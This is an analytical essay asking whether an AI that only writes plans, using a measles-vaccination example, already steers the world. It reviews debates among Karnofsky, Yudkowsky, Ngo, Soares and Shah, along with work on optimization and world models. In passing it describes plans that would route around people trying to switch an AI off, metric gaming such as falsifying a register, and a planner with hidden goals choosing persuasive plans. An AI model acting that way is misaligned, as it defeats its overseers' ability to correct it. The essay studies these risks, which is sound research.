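# Whether a plan good enough to achieve an outcome in the world already steers the world

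## The question and where it came from

AI safety researchers ask how people can use very capable AI systems without losing control of what those systems bring about. One of the older proposals is to let a system only give advice. It writes a plan, and people read it and take any action themselves. Such a system is usually called "tool AI", as opposed to an "agent", which acts for itself. Critics reply that a plan good enough to work must already allow for how the world, and the people carrying it out, will respond. They argue that anyone who follows such a plan has handed over much of the steering before acting.

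Suppose a health office asks an AI for a plan to raise measles vaccination in its district from 70% of young children to 95% within two years. The AI has no phone, no budget and no email account. It returns a forty-page document, and nurses, officials and parents do everything after that. They hire staff, order vaccine, open evening clinics and bring the children in. If the district has 10,000 young children, the office must reach 2,500 of the 3,000 whom present services miss, or five in every six. Most of the forty-page documents one could write on the subject would not get the office anywhere near that number.

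In this report, a plan is a written set of instructions meant to bring about a stated outcome when someone carries it out. Some instructions may be conditional, such as sending a mobile team if a village is still below 85% after nine months. The executor is the person or organisation that carries out the plan, here the health office with its nurses and, more loosely, the parents. The AI needs a world model to write a useful plan. A world model is whatever in the AI lets it predict the effects of an action, such as how many more families would come if the clinics stayed open until eight.

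Selection means using a score to pick one plan from many possible ones. A program can do this openly, by drafting a thousand plans and ranking them. Training can also do it in advance, by repeatedly adjusting the system until the plans it writes tend to score well. The optimization target is the quantity actually used to select plans, and it may differ from what the user requested. For example, the office wants children vaccinated, but if the score is the coverage figure in the district register, the target is that figure, which also rises when unvaccinated children are removed from the register.

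Writers on AI call a system "consequentialist" when it chooses its outputs for their predicted consequences. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work, describes such a system as doing X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y and it prefers Y. This usage is separate from the moral theory of the same name, which judges acts right or wrong by their results. A planner is consequentialist about clinics if it recommends evening clinics because it predicts higher coverage from them, but not if it recommends them because the last five plans in its files did so.

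### Steering, selection and aims

People who argue about AI planners often conflate three questions that can have different answers for the same plan. Does the plan steer events when people follow it? Did anything select the plan because it would steer events? Does the system that wrote the plan have its own aims?

Steering here means making a particular outcome happen across a range of circumstances that would otherwise have led elsewhere. Suppose the district's two years ran several times, with a late vaccine delivery in one run, a rumour about side effects in another and a flood in a third. If coverage ends near 95% in most of the runs, and would have varied widely without the plan, then the plan and the people carrying it out are together steering. A plan that works only when nothing goes wrong steers very little, even if nothing happens to go wrong. This test doesn't involve looking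 inside the AI, and it leaves open how to divide the credit between the plan and the people.

Whether anything selected a plan for its effect on vaccination coverage depends on the plan's history. A district might register every birth for the census and find that vaccination rises because its nurses now know where all the infants live, though nobody chose the scheme for that purpose. Conversely, a planner might choose, out of thousands of plans, the one it predicts will reach 95% coverage. If its world model has the wrong number of working refrigerators, the vaccine could spoil and the plan would produce no coverage at all.

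*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on trained systems that themselves search for plans, gives the example of a bottle cap. A human designer searched through possible tools for one that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself runs no search and has no goal. Forty pages of instructions are like the cap in that a search produced them, but they run no search and have no goal.

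The question about aims is therefore about the system that writes the plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization* counts a neural network as an optimizer if it searches through possible plans according to some objective. Training is itself a search of this kind, and it may produce a network that runs its own search, with an objective that nobody can take for granted. But by this definition, even a route finder that ranks roads by driving time is an optimizer while it computes an answer. "Aims of its own" should mean something stronger, an objective that the system pursues across requests, whatever the user asks for. A planner that ranks vaccination plans by predicted coverage, prints the best and stops has an objective but not yet an aim of its own. It would have one if it slanted every plan it wrote, whether for vaccination, roads or taxes, to make the district rely on it more.

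Whether a system is dangerous is a fourth question, and answering the other three doesn't settle it. In an email exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI the following year, describes a program that only prints predictions. He grants that it would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried about a greedy or malicious owner, who can do great harm even with a system that has no aims. A system with its own aims but a poor world model may be only a nuisance.

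### The exchange of 2012

Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or exceed humans across every kind of intellectual work. As Karnofsky understood it, the institute expected an AGI to be an agent that would try to maximise a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, so safety depended on getting that function right. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that this overlooked a safer design, and gave Google Maps as an example.

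Google Maps scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that the program isn't trying to increase any quantity in the world, so it has no reason to trick the driver. He wrote out a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including A, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that score well. Programmers can leave out the acting step wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Karnofsky thought that practically all software allowed this separation, and that people should picture AGI as a tool by default.

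He had already sketched the program in his emails to Tallinn. It builds a scoring function from the user's request, then goes through every possible action, predicting its outcome from a fixed body of data and scoring that outcome. It keeps the best action so far and reports the winner at the end. For the health office, an "action" would be a whole two-year plan, the score would be coverage in month twenty-four, and the output would be the forty-page plan. The prediction function is the world model, the scoring function sets the target, and comparing the scores selects the plan. The executor is outside the program and reads its output.

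Karnofsky believed that only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do, and asked which part worried Tallinn. Tallinn named the prediction function. He also asked whether it would be trivial to turn the tool into an agent by adding a main loop that uses the predictor to maximize some score. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely."

Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something, and he may well be right, since nothing in the sketch gives the program a stake in what happens after it prints. But the tool and the agent start with the same instruction, to find the action that would maximize P, and the two designs differ only after that action has been selected. Even if the tool wants nothing, people who follow its printed plan might drive the world toward P about as surely as an agent would have.

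Karnofsky knew of one answer to his proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had written earlier that even an AI built only to answer questions needs goals to decide how to think, since good answers are a narrow target among all the possible ones. In a reply that a reader reposted with the rest of the argument as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky said that the passage is vague and ignores how ordinary software already works. That seems fair, at least about goals. Hitting a narrow target shows that selection took place, but it takes a further argument to show that the system has goals.

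In his full response, later in 2012, Yudkowsky instead argued that judging which AI designs are safer takes specialists, whether the design is a tool or an agent. He ranked this as probably his most important point. He also objected to tool AI itself, because an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is simple in English but hard to write as mathematics. For example, one formal version of describing an action's consequences to a user has the program model both the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the facts after each possible explanation, and choose the explanation on that basis. Such a program chooses its words for their effect on a person, which is not what most people imagine when they hear "Google Maps".

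He also doubted that a planner could loop through every possible action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a solution, mathematicians needed fifteen years to prove that some position requires at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves every position in twenty or fewer. A planner for general problems would have to take shortcuts, and its plans would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the score.

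Yudkowsky thought the reporting step was no easier. A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. Designers might instead reward the planner for accurately telling users what will happen. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs on reading this and kills himself, which makes the forecast true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

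The story is extreme, and Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was inevitable. But it shows that a system can do harm solely through what someone reads, which the contrast between displaying and executing tends to obscure. He left open whether a planner that only advises might be the best design, and admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. He returned to the question in a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and other researchers have continued to propose AI without agency.

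Karnofsky gave up some of his confidence in the tool approach. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls once guessing that experts were unworried about AI risk because of something like the tool-agent distinction, which he no longer believed. His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, also gives technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what works, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools, which affects what people are likely to build. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had also made it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its results. This bears directly on safety, because Karnofsky had counted on users being able to inspect the reasoning behind a plan. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

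### Advice as a restriction

In 2012 Karnofsky described giving advice as what software usually does. Yudkowsky disputed this, pointing to trading programs and to stability control in cars. General-purpose AI systems now act too. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announces the wider release of "dots", assistants that take on continuing responsibilities. A dot may find that a television its owner bought has become cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the owner approves. The owner reviews every purchase. OpenAI also reports that dots have become less likely to ask for permission they already have.

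Experienced users supervise such systems differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Newer users let it run without approving individual steps in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so many of them seem to have moved from checking each step beforehand to watching the agent work and stepping in.

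The health office could have an agent like this send the reminders, book the clinics and reorder the vaccine. Limiting the AI to forty pages of advice would be the office's choice, and it would take more staff time and cause delays. The benefit depends on how much of the steering passes to the nurses and officials along with the work, and how much was already in the plan before they read it.

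## The argument that the steering is in the plan

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo in a chat room set up by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Nate Soares, who then headed the institute, moderated. Early in the log, Ngo thought it plausible that people could build AIs that understand the world better than humans do but pursue goals in it much less, and Yudkowsky disagreed. On the second day, Ngo gave the example of a system that makes far better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at.

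Yudkowsky replied by asking, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" He also asked why it should matter that the plans pass through people before having effects. In his example, a superintelligence designs microscopic machines. It could send the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory that makes proteins, or a person could read them off a screen and retype them into an email. He assumed Ngo would agree that the retyping makes nobody safer, and asked where the safety does come from.

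Ngo replied that the visual cortex recognises objects but doesn't seem to choose which ones to recognise for the sake of some result. He asked why a planning system couldn't be just as indifferent to results when it chooses which plans to output. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water". An animal can recognise a mouse without regard to what happens next, but a plan is a route from the present to some later state, and nobody can pick out good routes without regard to where they lead. He said the work itself is consequentialist, whatever system does it. He added that selecting plans for human approval would not avoid this, because approval is also a result.

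The planner that copies evening clinics from past plans forecasts nothing, but its plan can still point toward vaccination if past results determined which plans were available to copy. A cat that Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed shortly before shows how this can happen. The cat catches mice from all sorts of starting positions, though Yudkowsky conceded that it is hard to find the part of its brain that searches for mouse-catching movements. Each catch or miss adjusted bits of the brain, and the cat later draws on those bits. The health office's files are like the cat's brain if the office kept only the plans that had raised coverage. If it kept every plan, good or bad, the planner is still a counterexample, but there's little reason to expect the copied plan to work.

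Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any of this his main argument. He was answering Ngo's doubts, and he said he would have replied differently to someone with other doubts.

### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky used an "outcome pump" to separate the work of achieving an outcome from the agent that does it. He had described the pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) as a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If someone sets it to heads and flips a coin, the only future anyone lives through is one in which the coin comes up heads. The pump only removes the futures in which the outcome doesn't occur. It has no beliefs or wishes, and it doesn't work out how to make the coin land heads.

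Suppose the health office sets a pump to require that the district register show 95% coverage in month twenty-four. Without the pump, the district might have one chance in 10,000 of really vaccinating that many children. It might have one chance in 100 that a clerk tidying the records strikes off some 2,600 of the 3,000 unvaccinated children, which produces the same figure. If those are the only two ways to reach 95%, then out of a million possible futures the pump keeps 100 in which the children are vaccinated and 10,000 in which the clerk removes the names. The office therefore has a 99% chance of getting the altered register, even though nothing in the pump intends to cheat.

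Yudkowsky gives the example of a man in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. If the man asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building, an explosion would satisfy the request. In a passage reprinted in *value is complex and fragile*, Yudkowsky notes that a nuclear weapon would satisfy it even better.

He had told people to picture an AI that maximises paperclips as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. Some of those outputs would kill the operators. He explained in the debate that he wanted such devices to show people a fact about the world, which is that these outputs lead to more paperclips. It would remain a fact, he said, even if no such AI ever existed. He admitted that the picture had not helped many people.

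The pump shows that an output can lead to a particular result when no mind chose it. But Yudkowsky also mentioned that a time machine could do the equivalent of buying winning lottery tickets, which a superintelligence could not do without rigging the lottery. Suppose the office is lucky, and the pump delivers a future in which nurses do vaccinate 95% of the children. Someone writes down everything the nurses did and gives the list to the next district. The list would probably fail there, because the nurses' success depended on coincidences. One nurse knocked on the right door on the one evening when the family was home, and a delivery came a day before the road flooded. The pump selected those actions for their outcome, but the list doesn't steer, because it works in only one run of events. A planner without a time machine can't tell which run of events is coming, so its plan has to work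 in many of them.

### Soares's two propositions

After the second session, Soares wrote notes on what he thought Yudkowsky had been trying to get across. The notes rest on two propositions: "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition" and "If a plan is good enough to work, it's pretty consequentialist in practice".

Soares illustrated the first with a plan for founding a technology company. Most such plans fail, but he imagined one that brings wealth and acclaim to nearly anyone who follows it, because it contains very general methods for spotting competitors, working out their psychology and exploiting their weaknesses. Since its followers get rich in a wide variety of situations, whatever obstacles come up, Soares inferred that the plan must contain mechanisms for getting back on course. He said one can see this without believing that anything with objectives wrote the plan.

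The second proposition explains how a plan that works differs from one that only reads well. As an example of the second kind, Soares gave a plan for saving the world written by GPT-3, a 2020 language model far weaker than present ones. He expected such a plan to ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions and include steps that work against each other. A plan that works fits the circumstances in which it is carried out. The health office's plan does this if it sends a mobile team to villages still below 85%, rather than to the same villages whatever the figures.

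The steps of a working plan also don't undo each other. Soares gave the example of a plan that trades five oranges for two apples, then the two apples for four oranges, for a net loss of one orange each round. A health office would do the same if it paid to move nurses from the villages to the town in March and paid again to move them back in June. When all the steps work toward the same outcome, the plan behaves as if one consistent preference governed it. Yudkowsky compared this to a laser, whose light waves keep in step.

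Soares argued that a plan hits a narrow target only to the extent that something fitted its steps to that target. He thought this should feel almost like a tautology, and compared it to drawing a map of a maze. Someone who draws walls at random won't end up with the right map. The drawing matches the maze only to the extent that the real walls influenced where the lines went.

He then drew a more worrying consequence, that a plan able to cope with disturbances in general would also tend to cope with people trying to switch the AI off or change its direction. In his analogy, a laser that must hit a distant target needs ways to refocus in fog and to get around mirrors, and those people are further obstacles of the same kind. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy. It applies much better to an AI that is still acting than to a document, which can't adjust once the office stops following it. A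 written plan could make a change of mind harder only through steps people had already taken under it, such as signing a ten-year supply contract in the first month.

### The argument step by step

Together, these remarks make an argument that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares wrote out in quite this form:

1. A plan that reliably achieves a difficult outcome brings events to that outcome from many different circumstances, most of which would otherwise have led elsewhere.
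2. A plan can do this only if its steps fit the circumstances, don't undo each other, and correct for disturbances.
3. A plan with these features steers toward the outcome, whether a person, an AI or a mindless device produced it.
4. People who carry out the plan pass its steering on to the world.
5. Therefore an AI that only writes plans, if those plans reliably achieve difficult outcomes, steers the world through the people who follow them.

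The opening premise is close to true by definition, but it would be false without the word "reliably", because a bad plan can succeed by luck. Reliability matters even though the health office needs to succeed only once, in one district over two years, because it has to decide whether to trust the plan before it can know whether there will be a flood or a rumour. However, the premise doesn't account for surroundings that vary very little. A plan for running a sealed factory, for example, may achieve a very difficult outcome with few disturbances to deal with.

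The claim that a working plan must correct for disturbances has a gap, because spare capacity can also absorb them. A bridge carries traffic through storms because its engineers made the girders strong enough for more than the worst wind they expected, and its design contains no instructions for what to do when the wind rises. The health office could likewise order a third more vaccine than it needs and write no instructions for late deliveries. If a plan works across many circumstances, something must absorb the disturbances, but it may be spare capacity rather than correction. Spare capacity is a weaker defence against people who adapt, since a competitor will look for whatever the plan failed to allow for. Soares's company plan had to beat competitors, so his inference is more convincing there than it would be for a bridge.

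He also overstates the need for consistency when he writes that a plan works "precisely insofar as" it is consequentialist. The office could waste a tenth of its budget moving nurses back and forth and still reach 95%, if it had the money. Waste makes the plan fail only when it uses up the margin for error. A perfectly consistent plan can fail because the planner had the wrong number of refrigerators.

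Whether a plan with these features "steers" depends mostly on what the word means. By the definition used here it does, no matter who wrote it. "Consequentialist" is a worse word because a document doesn't make choices. Soares used "consequentialist" to describe how a plan performs when people follow it, while Ngo mostly used it to describe how a system chooses. Some of their disagreement comes from this difference in usage, and on that part they could both be right.

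The premise about people depends on how closely they follow the plan. Someone who retypes DNA sequences without understanding them adds nothing to the plan. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky joked that he could build a very safe planner, a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" If Ngo then saved the world, Ngo would have done the steering. Most real plans fall in between. An instruction to open evening clinics in four named villages leaves the nurses little to decide, whereas an instruction to make vaccination more convenient leaves them nearly everything. Yudkowsky replied that if people could save the world from a hint, they could have come up with the hint and started already. That is a fair reply about outcomes far beyond human ability, but less so about measles, where an office may never have thought of evening clinics.

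A plan-writing AI therefore steers the world only to the extent that its plans, rather than the judgement of the people following them, determine what those people do.

### The document and the people who follow it

Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system helps to locate the steering. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines it as a system that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, which he calls the basin of attraction, and does so despite disturbances along the way.

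One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly moves the guess in whichever direction reduces the error. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the program takes longer but still arrives at 1.41421. A satellite that is pushed slightly, by contrast, has no tendency to return to its old orbit.

Flint then imagines builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to build. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day. The chamber as a whole is an optimizing system whose target is a house that matches the blueprint. Flint deliberately doesn't divide it into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Without the builders, though, the blueprint and materials would not become a house. By this definition a document alone is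 not an optimizing system, but a document together with people who follow it can be. The health office's forty pages would qualify only together with the nurses, officials and district.

Flint also asks whether a tiny change to a system would send it toward a different target, a property he calls retargetability. A robot that moves vases has it, since changing a few bits of its memory would make it put the vase somewhere else, but a ball rolling into a valley does not. The sealed chamber has it because of the blueprint. If someone draws in another storey, the same builders with the same timber will build a taller house. The builders do the correcting, which might seem to favor tool AI, but the document sets the target they correct toward. Setting the target may be the most important part of the steering, and a plan-writing AI does it.

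We can therefore roughly divide the credit between the plan and the people who carry it out by changing each one while keeping the other fixed, and comparing how much the result changes.

The result of a bread recipe depends heavily on the cook. An instruction to bake until golden works in both cool and hot ovens only because the cook checks the loaf. A beginner may burn it, and an experienced baker can make bread without a recipe. A bridge design leaves less to the builders. Two competent contractors working from the same drawings will build almost the same bridge, although their crews will correct many mistakes along the way.

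In an election campaign, the steering could come from the plan or from the staff who carry it out. Opponents change their message in response to the campaign, so a calendar of rallies fixed in January may be useless by October. Either the staff revise the plan as they go, and so do much of the steering, or the plan already contains good instructions for whatever the opponents try. Soares's company plan is an extreme case of the second kind, with instructions so good that it hardly matters who follows them. He also counted people and an AI revising a plan together as a "plan" in his sense. This makes his propositions easier to defend, but much less informative about a document that an AI prints once.

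Flint's definition is only one proposal. *Defining optimization*, a set of undated research notes, describes finding a definition as one of a group's core research problems, and adds that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. Yudkowsky had earlier measured optimization by how improbable the result would be if nobody had aimed at it, whereas Flint looks for recovery from disturbance. The two approaches give different results for the outcome pump's list of actions. The list led to a very improbable result, so it scores highly on Yudkowsky's measure, but it fails Flint's test once the pump is gone and something changes.

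### Harm and wanting

The argument leaves open where a plan steers. Soares said explicitly that the choice of target is free, "hence the worry", but the target can also be a good one. A plan that brought real vaccination to 95% in every district that tried it would be welcome, and it would be as good an example of steering as any.

Even so, Soares had written that a plan able to force history into a narrow band is in a sense "scary regardless of its source". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found this hard to accept. In November 2021, he and Yudkowsky discussed the debate with Soares and Ngo, in an exchange published the following year as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Shah asked whether he or Soares, if much more intelligent, could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation improve its world and left the aliens able to correct it. If powerful plans are dangerous in themselves,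 the answer should be no. Soares said he would be able to write such a plan but would not be motivated to.

Shah concluded that the danger requires a badly motivated planner. Soares didn't dispute this, but replied that aiming a powerful optimizer is the hard part. If he had an optimizer that only produced correctable plans for whatever goal it was given, he would consider the problem mostly solved.

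Afterwards Shah described two ways to read the claim that the plan itself is dangerous. He had first taken it to mean that any plan capable of building microscopic machines is dangerous whoever wrote it, which he thought was obviously false if the author had good motives. He now took it to mean that reading the plan adds no safety, because a superintelligence with other goals would choose a plan that convinces its readers and still serves those goals. The later reading is the better argument, but it assumes that the planner has other goals, which doesn't follow from the claim that plans steer the world.

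Shah pressed this point when the conversation resumed. He said that when he asked why an AI would have harmful goals, people often told him what a very capable system would do if it had them. He rightly called this circular. He also listed arguments that aren't circular, such as that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are safe, or that training feedback is unlikely to specify the right one. In a follow-up, Yudkowsky gave two more reasons. Training on a score can produce a system whose aims match the score only in situations like those it trained on, and human ratings contain systematic errors that the system would learn. Either may be a good reason to worry, but both are about how people train and rate AI systems, so anyone who concludes that a plan is dangerous because it steers has to argue for them separately.

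Even if the steering is in the plan, the plan's author may not want anything. In a summary he wrote after the second session, Ngo contrasted an AI that works out the best plan for a scenario it is given with an AI that chooses what to say as a means to its own goals. Both must reason about consequences, but he held that only the second is a consequentialist. He defined consequentialism as problem-solving skills plus the use of those skills to choose actions that achieve goals. Yudkowsky had granted in the debate that a planner for purely hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous, but he thought people would imagine a much deeper difference than there is. In his discussion with Shah, he went further and said he would rather drop the word "agent".

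Ngo's distinction is sound, and it matters when one AI writes many plans, because only a planner with an aim of its own has a reason to slant them all the same way. It is less reassuring about a single plan, because a plan selected to raise the figure in the register can leave children unvaccinated whether or not the planner has an aim of its own.

### Ngo's charge about abstraction

Near the end of the second session, Ngo said that Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". He thought Yudkowsky's earlier arguments about self-improving AI had the same problem. Yudkowsky replied that failing to grasp an abstraction might feel like this from the inside. That may be so, but someone defending a bad abstraction could give the same reply.

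Ngo later made the charge more precise in a comment reproduced in the log of Shah and Yudkowsky. He wanted to know whether consequentialism was a well-defined concept or only an evocative metaphor before asking whether AI systems fit it. He compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, whose supporters can also say that it predicts all sorts of things. Since Yudkowsky found the full idea so hard to explain, Ngo asked for impressive predictions made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, because people don't judge calculus by whether it leads to the discovery of a planet, but ask how they know that the planets move as calculus describes.

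Ngo's demand for predictions asks too much of the claim about steering across circumstances, which is defined well enough to check, at least in principle. But the demand is fair when applied to what Yudkowsky and Soares also forecast, which is the kind of AI that would be able to write such plans. They expected that a system able to plan its way to very difficult outcomes would have learned a general kind of search, which it could use on people as readily as on proteins, and that accumulating shallow patterns would not be enough. That is a claim about what training produces, so a definition of steering can't settle it. Soares acknowledged that GPT had already surprised him by how much it could do with shallow patterns, and that he might go on being surprised.

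Ngo closed by saying that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way toward Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate on making AI safe. He found Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence not too implausible, but not compelling enough to support as much as Yudkowsky wanted them to.

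## What a planner must predict about the world and the people in it

The health office's plan might fail because evening clinics don't bring in more families, or because the nurses read it, decide they have no time for it and carry on as before. A planner that chooses plans by their results therefore has to predict both whether the staff will follow the plan and what would happen if they did.

The probability that a plan achieves its outcome is a sum over everything the executor might do after reading it:

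P(outcome | plan) = Σ P(action | plan, executor) × P(outcome | action)

The vertical bar means "given". For each possible action, the planner multiplies the chance that this executor would take it in response to the plan by the chance that it would lead to the outcome, then adds the products. The formula assumes that the plan affects the outcome only through what the executor does, so if a newspaper prints the plan and parents take offence, the planner has to count the parents among the executors.

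Suppose the planner must choose between two plans for reaching 95% coverage. Plan A sends nurses to the home of every unvaccinated child in the evenings and at weekends. It has a 90% chance of success if the nurses follow it, but they are already overworked, and there is only a 30% chance that they will. Plan B has the nurses check each child's vaccination record at ordinary clinic visits. It has a 70% chance of success if they follow it, and there is an 80% chance that they will. If the nurses ignore whichever plan they receive, the office still has a 10% chance of reaching its target.

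- Plan A: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34
- Plan B: 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.58

A planner that assumed the nurses would obey would recommend plan A, and the office would be much worse off. The chance that the nurses follow plan A would have to double to 60% for plan A to do as well as plan B.

The office could judge for itself which plan its staff would accept. Karnofsky's tool would have listed other high-scoring actions beside the best one. A planner could likewise print both plans, each with its chance of success if followed, and let the head nurse choose. She would then be doing some of the steering, and the planner would need no model of her staff. But a vaccination campaign depends on what people think of it much more than a bridge does, so the planner would still need a model of the parents, who decide whether to open the door to a nurse or bring a child to the clinic.

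### Whether success requires a world model

If a planner could succeed at a wide range of tasks just by copying past plans, its good plans would not be evidence that it knew much about the district or its nurses. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that bear on this.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. A causal model records which things influence which others, and how strongly, so the agent can use it to predict the effects of an intervention. In the paper's setting, the agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, which earns a score. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a certain value, tells the agent about the change, and asks for a new decision without retraining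 it. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible.

If the regret is zero after every change of the kind the theorem covers, then in almost all such tasks an observer could work out from the agent's decisions alone a complete causal model of everything that affects the score. If the regret is small, the model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. The observer mixes changes in varying proportions, finds the mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches, and works out the underlying probabilities from those mixtures.

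Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who must sort patients by risk after moving to a ward where they have all received some treatment. The doctor can't learn by making random decisions and seeing who gets worse. To do the job well straight away, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem covers only decisions that are scored but don't affect the environment, such as sorting patients by risk, which doesn't change their health. A vaccination plan falls outside it, because the plan is useful only if it changes what nurses do. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, since the restriction mainly simplified the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for agents whose actions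 affect their environment. A related paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car whose movements change how other drivers behave.

The other theorem concerns a variety of goals rather than changes. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an environment with a finite number of states, where the probability that an action leads from one state to another stays fixed over time. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

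Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂, whose error has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, suppose an agent is half as successful as the best possible one and the true probability is 50%. The estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth if the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, and within 5 points if it can handle goals with 401.

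The proof gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose each visit by a mobile team has some unknown chance of leading to a vaccination session in the village. The agent must make 100 visits, and its first action commits it to either at most 60 sessions or more than 60. It meets its goal if the outcome it committed to occurs, so a competent agent commits to the more likely one. Repeating the bet with other thresholds shows where the agent switches, and that threshold is close to the number of sessions it should expect. An agent can choose well at every threshold only if its choices reflect the true probability.

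So if copied plans succeeded at enough different goals, an observer could extract a model of the district from them, even if nothing inside the planner looked like a forecast. But Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model can also miss rare events such as floods, even if the planner does well at most goals. For the half-as-successful agent with 101 sub-goals, the error limit on an event with a true probability of 1% is about 2 percentage points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

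The result seems to hold even when agents are less reliable than the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. A simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, provided the agents did fairly well on average at long goals.

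Neither theorem strictly covers a system that writes one plan and never acts. Richens and colleagues assume an agent that sees each new state before picking its next action. A plan with conditions comes close, since "if a village is below 85% after nine months, send a mobile team" is a rule for picking an action after seeing a state. If a plan had such a rule for every situation, if the nurses followed it exactly, and if the planner could write equally good plans for many other goals, the theorem would apply to its plans. But a forty-page plan will leave the nurses to decide a great deal for themselves, so part of any model an observer extracted would come from the nurses rather than the planner. One successful plan for one goal implies much less about what the planner knows.

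Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no world model if all its goals must be met immediately after its first action. This result does not apply to a planner that prints one document, even though the planner acts only once, because its goal is coverage in month twenty-four and many events happen between the printing and that date.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved similar results for agents that act partly at random, do well only on average, and see only part of their environment. These conditions are closer to those of a planner working from patchy district records. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

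A planner doesn't have to learn that the nurses are overworked if developers score its plans by how well they would work when followed exactly. It does have to learn this if they score plans by the coverage that districts actually reach, because otherwise it will keep recommending plan A. Training a planner on real results therefore also trains it to predict how the people carrying out its plans will act.

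### What people do with AI advice

In each of three randomised trials, people who acted on advice from AI systems gained much less than the systems seemed able to offer.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

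When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and named relevant conditions more often.

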